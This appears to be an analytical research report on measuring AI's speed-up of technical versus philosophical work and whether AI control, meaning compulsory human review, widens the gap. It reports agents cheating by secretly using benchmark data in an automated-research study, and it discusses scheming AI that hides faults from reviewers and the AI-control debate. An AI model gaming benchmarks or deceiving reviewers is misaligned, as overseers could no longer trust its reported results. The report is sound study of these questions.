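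For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed. If a model behaved well in 60 per cent of the tests before training and 80 per cent after, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method makes no progress on one of them, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

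The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents sometimes cheated, for instance by secretly using benchmark data. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

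Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted one version of each idea and could not use its score to improve it, whereas the agents could do so many times. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear about five points better than it was. Under the same assumptions, the best of four human ideas, about the number submitted per failure, would appear only about two points better.

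The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply than that they are better researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. But people had chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks and built the system that stopped the agents from cheating. An estimate of the speed-up would have to include those hours, spread over every later problem the same system could be used for.

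### Open-ended research

Researchers often work without a score to improve, and have to decide which hypothesis to pursue, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data it is not suited to. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded what the agents wrote.

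Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

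Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly added caveats to their claims in response, although they needed better experiments.

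The sample is very small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which could do better. None of the papers from these runs was accepted, though the graders thought a few minor findings were interesting. A researcher who gave the AI only the engineering and made the decisions personally might have saved a lot of time, but the experiment did not measure that.

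### Whole laboratories

A laboratory's total speed-up would include every kind of work. Outsiders can seldom measure it, though companies publish their own claims. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI does not mention this contribution in its 81-page technical account of its models.

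The speed-up depends on how much human time AI saves on the work it takes over, as well as on the share of work it takes over, so an accurate figure for the share is not enough to calculate it. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work, measured in human hours, and divides the human time for that share by *s*, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. An AI that took over a quarter of a laboratory's work and needed no human time would speed the laboratory up by a third, if people had no extra checking to do.

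In programming, AI's share of the code can be much larger than the resulting rise in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and that this raises output by 3.6 per cent. If programmers only wrote such functions, and AI wrote its share without taking any of their time, the formula would give a rise of about 41 per cent. In practice, programmers also have to plan, test and correct, and some of what AI writes replaces code they would have written quickly themselves.

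### Do gains shrink as checking gets harder?

The evidence suggests that AI models do better research when they have a score to guide them, although few of the results are comparable. The studies by Chen and Kirgis come closest, because both used Claude Opus 4.8. In Chen's study, the model had a score and found methods that beat ideas experienced researchers had spent up to eight hours on. In Kirgis's study, it had no score and wrote papers that experts rejected, but the human standard was also much higher, because the model was competing with months of a team's work.

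A comparison within Kirgis's experiment avoids that difficulty. The same agents, with the same budget and the same question, did well at engineering and badly at deciding what to investigate. An agent that repairs a crashed machine can check at once whether the repair worked, but one that abandons a promising hypothesis may never get evidence that this was a mistake. Checkability and task length are both plausible explanations for the difference. Choosing a direction for a week of research may be hard because the consequences appear late, and AI could struggle with a long project even if someone could check the final result perfectly.

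The contrast between OpenAI's mathematics and Kirgis's rejected papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and published what it considered the significant results of about 4,000 attempts, while Kirgis and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model and reported the failures. Gains in software also vary for reasons that have little to do with checking. A study by He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Old code may depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, or use technology that AI handles less well. Similarly, app use may have failed to rise only because people already have enough apps.

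Even a clear pattern would not show that oversight is responsible, since AI may simply learn better where developers can mark its work automatically.

Measurement gets worse along the same scale, which could hide part of the pattern. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research can look compelling and contain critical errors that nobody detects, and such work would count as accepted. Kirgis's graders had spent months on the questions and could see errors that ordinary reviewers might have missed. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A study that relied on reviewers' acceptance could report a substantial speed-up in research that was mostly wrong.

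Technical progress also includes much hard-to-check work, such as choosing research questions and deciding which products to build. If AI speeds up proofs and code but not these decisions, technology as a whole will accelerate less than the most striking results suggest, and its lead over philosophy will grow more slowly. An AI that learned to make these decisions well would remove that limit, but the same kind of judgement might also help in philosophy.

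## How to measure what AI adds to moral and philosophical work

A speed-up is harder to calculate for philosophy than for software. Working hours are as easy to record in philosophy as in any other field, but accepted work is harder to count because philosophers disagree about what progress in their field would be.

### What would count as progress

One common definition of philosophical progress relies on truth. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, adopt Lewis Ross's version, in which philosophy progresses when philosophers come to know more philosophical truths or get closer to knowing them, for example by detecting errors or asking worthwhile questions. The field itself has to progress, so it is not enough for one isolated philosopher to learn something.

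This may be a good account of what progress is, but nobody can use it to measure progress directly, so any measurement has to rely on signs of progress. To count the philosophical truths that philosophers know, we would first have to know which philosophical claims are true. Steps towards those truths, such as finding objections to a view, are easier to count, but a philosopher who finds twenty objections has made more progress than one who finds five only if the extra fifteen matter.

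Agreement among experts is the most obvious sign of progress, and philosophy has little of it. Clay and Ontiveros cite David Chalmers's 2015 paper *Why isn't there more progress in philosophy?* as an example of work on perennial questions, such as whether God exists. Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers are very far from converging on the hard questions he thinks a good future depends on. Agreement may be more common on smaller points. For example, two people who disagree about duties to future generations can agree that discounting a future harm because it may never happen is different from discounting it merely because it is later.

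Agreement is also an unreliable sign of progress. Suppose a survey finds that the share of philosophers who hold the most popular view about future people has risen from 40 to 70 per cent in ten years. They may have found a better argument, or they may have started asking the same AI system. Ten philosophers who reach a view independently are much better evidence for it than ten who got it from one source, but a survey would count them equally. Progress can also reduce agreement, for example when someone finds a flaw in a widely accepted argument.

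Someone could instead count better arguments and useful distinctions. But AI can produce distinctions without limit, and a judge has to decide which ones are useful.

Eliminated errors are easier to recognise. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers now plausibly know that average utilitarianism is wrong. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing. Suppose everyone alive is in agony, with a wellbeing of −100. Adding a million people at −90 would raise the average, so the theory implies that it would make the world better. Most people are confident that creating a million people in agony would be no improvement. But rejecting one theory doesn't show how many others remain, or whether the right one is among them.

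A change in practice is the easiest sign to observe. If arguments about the interests of insects led farmers to use different pesticides, anyone could look up the pesticide sales. But farmers also change their practices because of prices and laws, and a bad but persuasive argument would change them just as effectively as a good one.

### Questions with defensible answers

Some philosophical questions have answers that nearly every expert would accept, even when the questions are part of a larger dispute. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, includes both questions of this kind and questions that experts dispute. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. The player can take only the closed box or both boxes.

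Under causal decision theory, the player considers only what her choice will cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more, and she should take both. Under evidential decision theory, she treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, she can expect $990,000 from the closed box alone and $11,000 from both, so she should take only the closed box.

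An examiner can ask an AI system what each theory recommends and mark the answer right or wrong. She can also change the details to test whether the system is reasoning or repeating a familiar story. If the predictor were right only 50.01 per cent of the time, for example, the player should take both boxes under either theory. But philosophers argue about which theory the player should use, and the examiner has no agreed answer to that question.

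*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for a similar ability in law. Judges who work from the same statutes and precedents can reach different judgments because they hold different views of what law is. The test measures how well language models understand these views and, separately, how well they apply them in legal reasoning. A model that did well at both could help a judge work out what her own view implies, though she would still have to decide whether to hold it.

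Good results on such tests would be a reason to use AI to work out a theory's implications. They would be a poor guide to how useful AI is in the rest of philosophy, because the tests can only include questions that examiners know how to grade.

### Moral reasoning marked against a rubric

When a question has no agreed answer, examiners can still mark the reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with its own marking scheme. In some, an AI advises a person, such as someone who wonders whether to force herself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked. In others, the AI has to act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

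The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write the rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one. A rubric has at least 20 criteria, which the experts weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful to the answer). A response gets full marks only if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

There are 23,018 criteria, so the researchers used a language model to do the marking. To test it, they had two experts independently mark responses to 100 dilemmas. The experts agreed well, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The chosen model scored at least 76 out of 100 for accuracy against the experts' marks. Another model scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. The chosen model therefore makes a fair number of mistakes, but these will largely cancel out over thousands of criteria unless it favours some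 style of answer.

The researchers tested 14 models and marked the reasoning each produced before its final answer. The models met between 72 and 86 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27 to 65 per cent of the criteria for logical reasoning, which cover how an answer weighs conflicting considerations. The individual results for logical reasoning average 47.9 per cent, although the text gives the average as 41.5. All the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

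The scores were at most weakly correlated with the same models' results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning (between −0.25 and 0.22). But with only 14 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It is therefore only weak evidence that skill at checkable work does not carry over to ethics.

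Length also distorts the comparison. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and in all five model families the researchers compared, a smaller model outscored the largest. When they corrected for length, so that reasoning twice as long needed twice the marks to get the same score, the largest model scored highest in four of the five. Whether to reward thoroughness or brevity depends on what good moral reasoning is, and collecting more data won't settle that.

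The researchers also checked whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong case for one choice and another group did the same for the opposite choice. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers wanted this result because a rubric for a disputed question should be fair to both sides. But if one choice is right, a strong case for the wrong one scores about as well, so the rubrics can show that a model has become more careful but not that it has come closer to the right answer.

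Even the experts' best answers, at about 500 words long, received little more than half marks. A low score for a model is therefore weak evidence that it reasons worse than a philosopher.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tests whether models can reason within a given moral theory. Models scored about 66 per cent on Kant's duty-based ethics and 65 per cent on utilitarianism, but only 58 per cent on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57 per cent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. The researchers suggest that models may do better on the first two because academics have written more about them, or because of how companies train models. If so, philosophers who relied on AI would get more help developing some moral views than others, even if those views were no more promising.

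### Ratings by readers and experts

Researchers can also ask readers to rate how thoughtful, trustworthy and correct an AI system's moral advice is compared with a human adviser's. These ratings measure perceived expertise. A patient who rates a doctor's manner can later find out whether the diagnosis was right, but readers who rate moral advice have only their impressions of it.

Readers also tend to give high ratings to advice they already agree with. Suppose seven readers in ten wrongly believe that someone should never report a relative's fraud. An adviser who repeats their mistake will probably get better ratings than one who corrects it. Readers' opinion of a moral judgement can also depend on whether they think AI wrote it. Hiding the author's name doesn't fully solve this problem, because readers may guess from the judgement's length or lack of typing errors.

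Experts should be harder to impress than non-specialists. In an early test, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked people to tell its answers from his. Experts on Dennett found this difficult. However, *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, concludes that such imitations convince mainly non-specialists and that professionals notice subtle differences.

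GPT-3 was very weak by current standards, and nobody would have asked it to continue Dennett's research. Yet it could sometimes pass for him, which suggests that even experts rely a good deal on style. A system better than Dennett would fail the test, because experts would notice that its answers were unlike his.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues in which 16 philosophy scholars rated answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The scholars thought AI was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge, but weak in originality and back-and-forth argument. As they came to recognise its formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking.

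The scholars may have learned from experience what AI lacked, or they may have raised their standard so that AI would still fall short. In either case, a rating from the third year doesn't mean the same as one from the first, so the change in ratings cannot show how much AI improved. Researchers could avoid this by having the same judges rate old and new answers in random order on a single day. With only 16 scholars, though, even a well-designed comparison would detect only large differences.

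### Publication

A journal's decision to accept a philosophy paper may seem the natural counterpart to merging code. In summer 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, published an article that Anthropic's Claude had mostly written. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, says that Claude wrote all of it, but Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes a joint effort in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. He compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor working with a doctoral student.

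The article shows that AI can do much of the writing for a paper that a good journal will print, but it is weak evidence of a speed-up. The journal knew that Claude had written most of the text and treated publication as an experiment, so it may not have applied its usual standard. Whether AI sped up the work also depends on how many hours Goldstein spent, how long he would have needed alone, and how many similar attempts by other people failed.

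*After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, in Daily Nous, reports that the journal then decided to ban AI-authored content. From then on, the number of AI-written articles it publishes will reflect that policy, regardless of how good the articles are.

Such a policy can be defended even if some AI-written papers are good. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so they use what they know about an author to decide how far to trust details they can't check. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence about process may be harder to get with AI. The argument depends on human experts thinking better than language models, so it will weaken if the models improve.

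Acceptance by journals may become less informative. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees have used AI to write their reports. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 manuscripts a year and publish 10. It now receives 300, but still only 10 are worth publishing, and each manuscript takes ten hours to referee. Referees then spend 2,000 more hours a year to find the same number of good papers. Unless AI saves at least 2,000 hours of work on those ten papers, it has slowed the field down. If referees avoid the extra work by letting AI write their reports, the journal has changed its standard of acceptance.

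A competition could show more clearly how good AI-written philosophy is. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by the end of October 2026. Each essay had to be written mainly by AI, and entrants had to explain how they produced it. The judges, who are philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

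Prizes rank the entries against each other, so the winning essay could be publishable or just the best of a poor collection. It will also be a selected example, because an entrant can generate a hundred essays and submit the best three. The reports on method could be more useful than the ranking if they show how much of each essay's quality came from human guidance. One commenter on the announcement wonders whether the winning methods will only correct faults that AI companies would soon fix anyway, or make AI better at philosophy in ways that will still matter in five years.

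### What philosophers report

Some philosophers say AI already helps them a great deal. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, credits ChatGPT Pro with "enormous uplift" in formal analytic philosophy, which uses logic and mathematics, according to the summary of his February 2026 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. It helped him formalise parts of a theory he calls the saturation view, whose mathematics would have been beyond his training. The theory holds that variety is valuable in itself and that further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value.

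In a simplified version, the first life of a given kind is worth 1 and each further copy is worth half as much as the one before. Any number of identical lives is then worth less than 2 in total, so three different lives, worth 3, are better than a billion copies of one. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it doesn't settle the moral question of whether a life really adds less value because a similar one exists elsewhere. MacAskill's experience is therefore good evidence that AI helps with the part of philosophy that is easiest to check.

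It is also hard to express as a speed-up, because if he could not have done the mathematics alone, there is no unassisted time to compare against. A fairer comparison might be the time he would have needed to find a mathematician and explain the theory to her.

Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, rates current models more modestly, placing their answers to philosophical questions above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one person's impression of the answers' quality, which can be a poor guide to how much time they save. A professor may get a lot of help from an assistant who knows less than she does if she can quickly tell which suggestions are worth pursuing, but little from a better one if she has to think through every answer from the beginning.

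Other philosophers distrust such reports. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) quotes Dan Kaufman, who complains that some colleagues liken AI to a spell-checker while others make grandiose claims for it. Those who have gained the most from AI are probably the most likely to talk about it, so published reports may overstate the typical benefit.

### Help with parts of the work

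Much of the disagreement may come from lumping together tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. Clay and Ontiveros, writing when GPT-4 was new, list six kinds of tool that could help philosophers by recommending relevant reading, summarising it, mapping how positions are connected, simulating an opponent, translating arguments into formal logic and drawing out their consequences. They argue that philosophers with such tools would do nearly every part of their work better and so be significantly more likely to reach the truth.

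The second step is the doubtful one. A philosopher who finds more objections and leaves fewer gaps in her arguments will probably drop some bad views. But if two consistent views survive every known objection, more help of the same kind may leave her with two well-defended views and no way to choose between them.

Clay and Ontiveros are building a system called Pensatura that combines several of these functions. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, says the aim is to provide deep philosophical judgement quickly enough to inform important decisions. The working prototype deals with philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion, so that later inquiries can challenge either. It also uses Lean, a proof-checking language, to check arguments that have a formal version.

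Translating an argument into Lean can hide a mistake as well as expose one. For example, someone might argue that a program is conscious because it is aware of its surroundings, and that it deserves moral consideration because it is conscious. "Conscious" may mean "responsive" in the first step and "able to feel" in the second. If the translator uses one symbol for both meanings, Lean will accept the argument. The gap becomes obvious only if someone first notices the ambiguity and the translator gives each meaning its own symbol.

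Others expect AI to help most with organising what people have already thought. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* argues that this is AI's most likely role in the near future, ahead of independently producing human-level philosophy. Laas, in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, reports that the philosopher Louis Vervoort thinks language models already map existing solutions very well. Vervoort expects them to take over more and more of the next step, building a consistent theory that solves several related problems at once. For free will, such a theory would have to fit both the scientific account of causes and the common belief that people are responsible for what they freely choose.

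Laas replies that solving problems is only part of philosophy. Socrates, for example, mostly made people doubt what they thought they knew. AI can produce any number of new questions, but people have to decide which ones are philosophical. Laas also notes that people want understanding as well as answers. If he is right, an AI system could give a correct answer about duties to future people and much of the philosophical work would remain, because people would still have to understand why the answer was correct.

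### Is there a measured speed-up?

None of these studies measured how much AI speeds up philosophy, so they provide no figure to compare with those for software. Tests such as *MoReBench* measure how well AI reasons by itself, not how much more people accomplish with it.

Researchers could measure how much AI speeds up one limited philosophical task, finding errors in arguments. They could insert a flaw into each of a set of published arguments and ask philosophers to find it, with AI for a randomly chosen half of the arguments and without it for the rest. The researchers could check the answers because they would know where they had put the flaws. If philosophers found six flaws an hour with AI and three without it, AI would have doubled their speed at finding errors. But the researchers could only insert flaws they understood, and the mistakes that hold philosophy back may be ones that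 nobody has recognised yet.

To measure AI's effect on whole papers, researchers could randomly assign philosophers to work with or without it, record everyone's hours, including the judges', and have the judges assess the papers without knowing who used AI. A second panel could reassess the papers five years later, after critics have had time to find faults. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and it would still measure only what careful philosophers accept, which may differ from what is true.

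Human hours may also become a less useful unit. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving a significant part of the research. If a department spent $1 million on computing and got twice as many good papers from the same staff hours, its output per human hour would double. That measure would leave out the $1 million, which might have paid for several more philosophers.

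Until someone runs such a study, we can calculate how large the effect would have to be. He and colleagues' main estimate was that AI raised programmers' output by 46 per cent at one company. To match that, AI would have to save philosophers about 32 per cent of the time they spend on each accepted result. If a philosopher spends 30 per cent of her time finding and summarising literature, and AI does this five times as fast, she works about 1.32 times as fast overall. Even if AI reduced the time for literature to zero, the speed-up would be only 1.43. To match the programmers, the philosopher would also need help with the other 70 per cent of her work, much of which is deciding what to believe.

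## How to tell whether control is what widens the gap

If a good study found that AI speeds up technical work three times as much as philosophical work, it would support claim B, that AI widens the gap, but not claim C, that control is responsible. To find the cause, we need to know how large a lag control would produce and what evidence would point to a different cause.

### How compulsory review limits the speed-up

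Suppose people must review every AI output before they use it. Let *a* be the share of a field's work that they can delegate to AI, measured by the hours it would take without AI. Let *c* be the time one review takes, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the same work herself. Let *q* be the share of outputs that reviewers accept. When they reject an output, the AI produces another. The AI's own time is not counted, because the speed-up is measured in human hours.

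Reviewers who accept a share *q* of outputs need 1/*q* reviews on average to get one they accept. If they accept half, for example, they need two. Each accepted piece of work therefore costs *c*/*q* of the time it would take by hand. A job that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *a* hours for the part people still do themselves and *a* · *c*/*q* hours for the part they delegate, so the speed-up is

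*S* = 1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a* · *c*/*q*].

This is the earlier formula for a whole laboratory, with *q*/*c* as the factor by which AI reduces human time on the work it takes over. Delegation saves time only if *c* is smaller than *q*. If a review takes 60 per cent as long as doing the work and reviewers accept half of what they review, each accepted piece takes 1.2 times as long as doing it by hand.

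Close to that limit, small differences between reviewers can have large effects. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, if delegating once is worthwhile, delegating every time is even better, so she does best to delegate always or never. A slight change in her ability to catch errors can switch her from one to the other. Of two philosophers who are almost equally good at spotting bad arguments, one might therefore use AI for most of her work and the other for none. Strict control forbids delegating without checking, so anyone for whom checking takes too much effort has to go back to working by hand.

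### An invented example

The figures in the table are all invented. They assume that AI is equally good at technical work and philosophy. In both fields, people can delegate 80 per cent of the work, and 70 per cent of what the AI produces is sound. The fields differ only in how well people can review the results and how much effort that takes.

| | Technical work | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs that reviewers accept | 95% | 80% |
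| Unsound outputs that reviewers accept | 5% | 60% |
| All outputs that reviewers accept (*q*) | 68% | 74% |
| Cost of one review (*c*) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Speed-up with review | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Unsound share of accepted AI work | 2% | 24% |
| Speed-up without review | 5 | 5 |
| Unsound share of AI work without review | 30% | 30% |

Reviewers accept a larger share of the philosophy than of the technical work because they let through so many unsound arguments. A high acceptance rate can therefore indicate weak review. AI assistance still speeds up philosophy much less than technical work, because each review takes more than half as long as writing the argument.

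In this example, AI speeds up technical work and philosophy equally without review, but with review it speeds up technical work 2.67 times as much as philosophy. Control therefore causes the whole gap, although it also keeps a lot of unsound work out of use, especially in technical fields.

The result changes if AI is worse at philosophy. If people can delegate only 30 per cent of philosophical work and everything else stays the same, the speed-up in philosophy is 1.06 with review and 1.43 without. The speed-up in technical work is 2.97 times as large with review and 3.5 times as large without, so control now reduces the ratio. Control slows technical work more than philosophy because people delegate more technical work and so have more to review.

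With these figures, control widens the ratio only if people can delegate more than about 42 per cent of philosophy. More generally, dividing the speed-up without review by the speed-up with review shows that control slows a field by a factor of

1 + [*a*/(1 − *a*)] · *c*/*q*.

Control widens the ratio if this factor is larger for philosophy than for technical work. Time-consuming review can widen it only if *a* is also large enough for the added time to matter.

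### Counting only sound work

These speed-ups include all the work that reviewers accept, but a fair test of claim C should count only work that careful judges would later uphold. Suppose for simplicity that all work done by hand is sound. With review, and with 80 per cent of both fields delegated, the speed-up in sound technical work is 3.09, almost the same as before. In philosophy it is 0.95. Philosophers would produce slightly less sound work per hour than without AI, because the time they save doesn't make up for the bad arguments they accept.

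Without review, sound work would speed up by a factor of 3.8 in both fields. Philosophers would have far more sound arguments than under control, but nobody would know which arguments were sound. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether people could sort the arguments before acting on the unsound ones.

Counting only sound work also makes control more likely to widen the ratio. For control to widen it, people must be able to delegate about 23 per cent of philosophy, down from 42 per cent when all accepted work counts. The threshold falls because technical review removes nearly all the unsound work, which makes up for much of the time it takes, while philosophical review takes longer and removes less. If people can delegate 30 per cent of philosophy, control widens the ratio from 2.92 to 3.15 when only sound work counts, but narrows it when all accepted work counts. Anyone who reports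 that control widens or narrows the gap should therefore say which kind of work they counted.

A strict overseer might allow at most 5 per cent unsound work, rather than 24 per cent. One technical review already meets that standard. In philosophy, each further independent approval raises the odds that an argument is sound by only a third, so she would need eight approvals in a row. Even if reviewers stopped at the first rejection, each argument that passed would take about 18 times as much human time as writing one by hand. Philosophers would do better not to use AI for this work, so their speed-up would be 1.

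### What the formula leaves out

People may redo rejected work themselves instead of asking the AI to try again, as in the model of Huang and colleagues. Each delegated piece then takes time *c* + 1 − *q*, and the speed-ups in the example fall to 1.87 for technical work and 1.13 for philosophy, a ratio of 1.66. Delegation still saves time only if *c* is below *q*, but control has a smaller effect on the ratio because technical workers lose much more time on rejected work.

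The formula also assumes that a reviewer is free whenever an output is ready. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that AI can propose more chip designs than engineers and testing software have time to examine. The number of accepted changes may then fall even as proposals increase, much as reviewers fell behind at the software company discussed earlier.

The work a review takes may also depend on how much earlier work people have to check again. Wang notes that changing one line that controls many parts of a chip can upset its timing, while a long rewrite may leave the rest of the design unaffected. Philosophical arguments can depend on each other in a similar way. If a one-page argument persuades someone that a harm doesn't count less for being far in the future, she has to reconsider every conclusion that relied on the opposite view.

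### Checks people would make anyway

Comparing strict review with no review exaggerates the effect of control, because people would check an AI's work for mistakes even if they were sure of its aims. Professors check students' theses without suspecting sabotage, and programmers test code written by colleagues they trust. Control accounts only for the extra checking needed because people don't trust the AI.

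Carlsmith gives an example of why distrust requires more than ordinary review. An employer who reviews an employee's code may catch innocent mistakes but miss faults the employee deliberately hid.

Suppose a philosopher would spend 0.4 of the writing time reviewing an argument from an AI she trusted, instead of 0.6 under control. Suppose also that technical review takes 0.1 of the writing time either way, because the same tests run whoever wrote the code, and that reviewers accept the same outputs as before. With 80 per cent of the work in both fields delegated, ordinary review gives philosophy a speed-up of 1.58, and the speed-up in technical work is 1.99 times as large. Control raises that ratio to 2.67. Most of the gap would therefore exist without control, because philosophy takes a long time to check even when people trust the source.

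*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) gives a reason to think that ordinary mistakes are the larger problem. Wentworth expects a company to ask an early, roughly human-level AI how to make a much more powerful system safe, and to get poor work that looks fine at first glance. The company cannot safely test the proposal by building the powerful system, so it may believe it has solved the problem when it hasn't. Asking the AI to criticise its proposal or prove that it works may not help, because it is easier to find arguments that sound good to the company's researchers than to solve the problem. Establishing that the AI isn't deceiving anyone wouldn't help either, since an honest system can also be wrong.

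Wentworth's point about checking concerns alignment research, but it applies at least as well to ethics. An AI with no hidden aims could write a plausible but mistaken argument about duties to future people, and reviewers would have as much trouble spotting the mistake as if the AI had made it deliberately.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of AI control, replied that Wentworth had described its main limitations reasonably well. He still thought that preventing early systems from deliberately subverting people's work deserved a substantial share of safety research. He also said that getting useful research from AI that isn't scheming is not a control problem. About eight months later, Wentworth commented that they had identified their disagreement but not debated it. He expected scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expected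 the opposite. If Wentworth is right, much of the effort of review goes to catching poor work and would still be needed after people stopped worrying about scheming.

Researchers could find out which problem matters more by measuring how many unsound arguments get through ordinary review when the source has no hidden aims. Doctoral students could roughly stand in for such an AI. Some could reinsert mistakes they had made innocently in earlier drafts, while others could write arguments designed to deceive the reviewers. If reviewers missed both kinds about equally often, they would have to check about as much whether or not they distrusted the source, and control would add little work. If they caught most innocent mistakes but few deliberate ones, distrust would add substantially to the checking needed.

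### Lack of ability

AI may lag in philosophy simply because it is not very good at philosophy. This explanation fits the present well, because philosophers today work under almost none of the restrictions that controlled AI assistance would involve. A philosopher can ask a commercial chatbot any question and use the answer if she likes it. Some journals refuse AI-written papers, but she can still learn from what an AI writes. If AI gives her little help, strict oversight is probably not the main reason.

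In April 2025, Carlsmith already considered the best AI systems decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and found them helpful in thinking through conceptual questions. He thought it was unclear whether conceptual research would be much harder to automate than empirical science. Like Shah, he pointed out that conceptual research depends less on physical experiments, so it might even be easier. But good answers may not save a professional much time, a caveat that also applies to the similar rating by Bentham's Bulldog.

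Researchers could test whether the gap comes from control or from the AI's lack of ability by having experts grade unreviewed AI output without knowing its source. If most of it is unsound, removing oversight would not help much. If most of it is sound but people working under strict rules use little of it, control becomes a more likely explanation.

The difficulty is that a weak check is also a poor way to measure ability. Let *t* be the share of sound arguments that experts accept and *f* the share of unsound ones. If they accept a share *q* of everything, the sound share must be

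(*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Using the figures in the table, if experts accept 74 per cent of an AI's philosophical arguments, 70 per cent are sound. If they accept 70 per cent, only half are sound. A difference of four percentage points in acceptance therefore changes the estimate by twenty points in philosophy, but would change it by less than five in technical work. To estimate the sound share to within ten points, with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 1,850 philosophical arguments but only about 100 pieces of technical work. Even these samples are large enough only if researchers know how often the experts are wrong, which they don't in philosophy.

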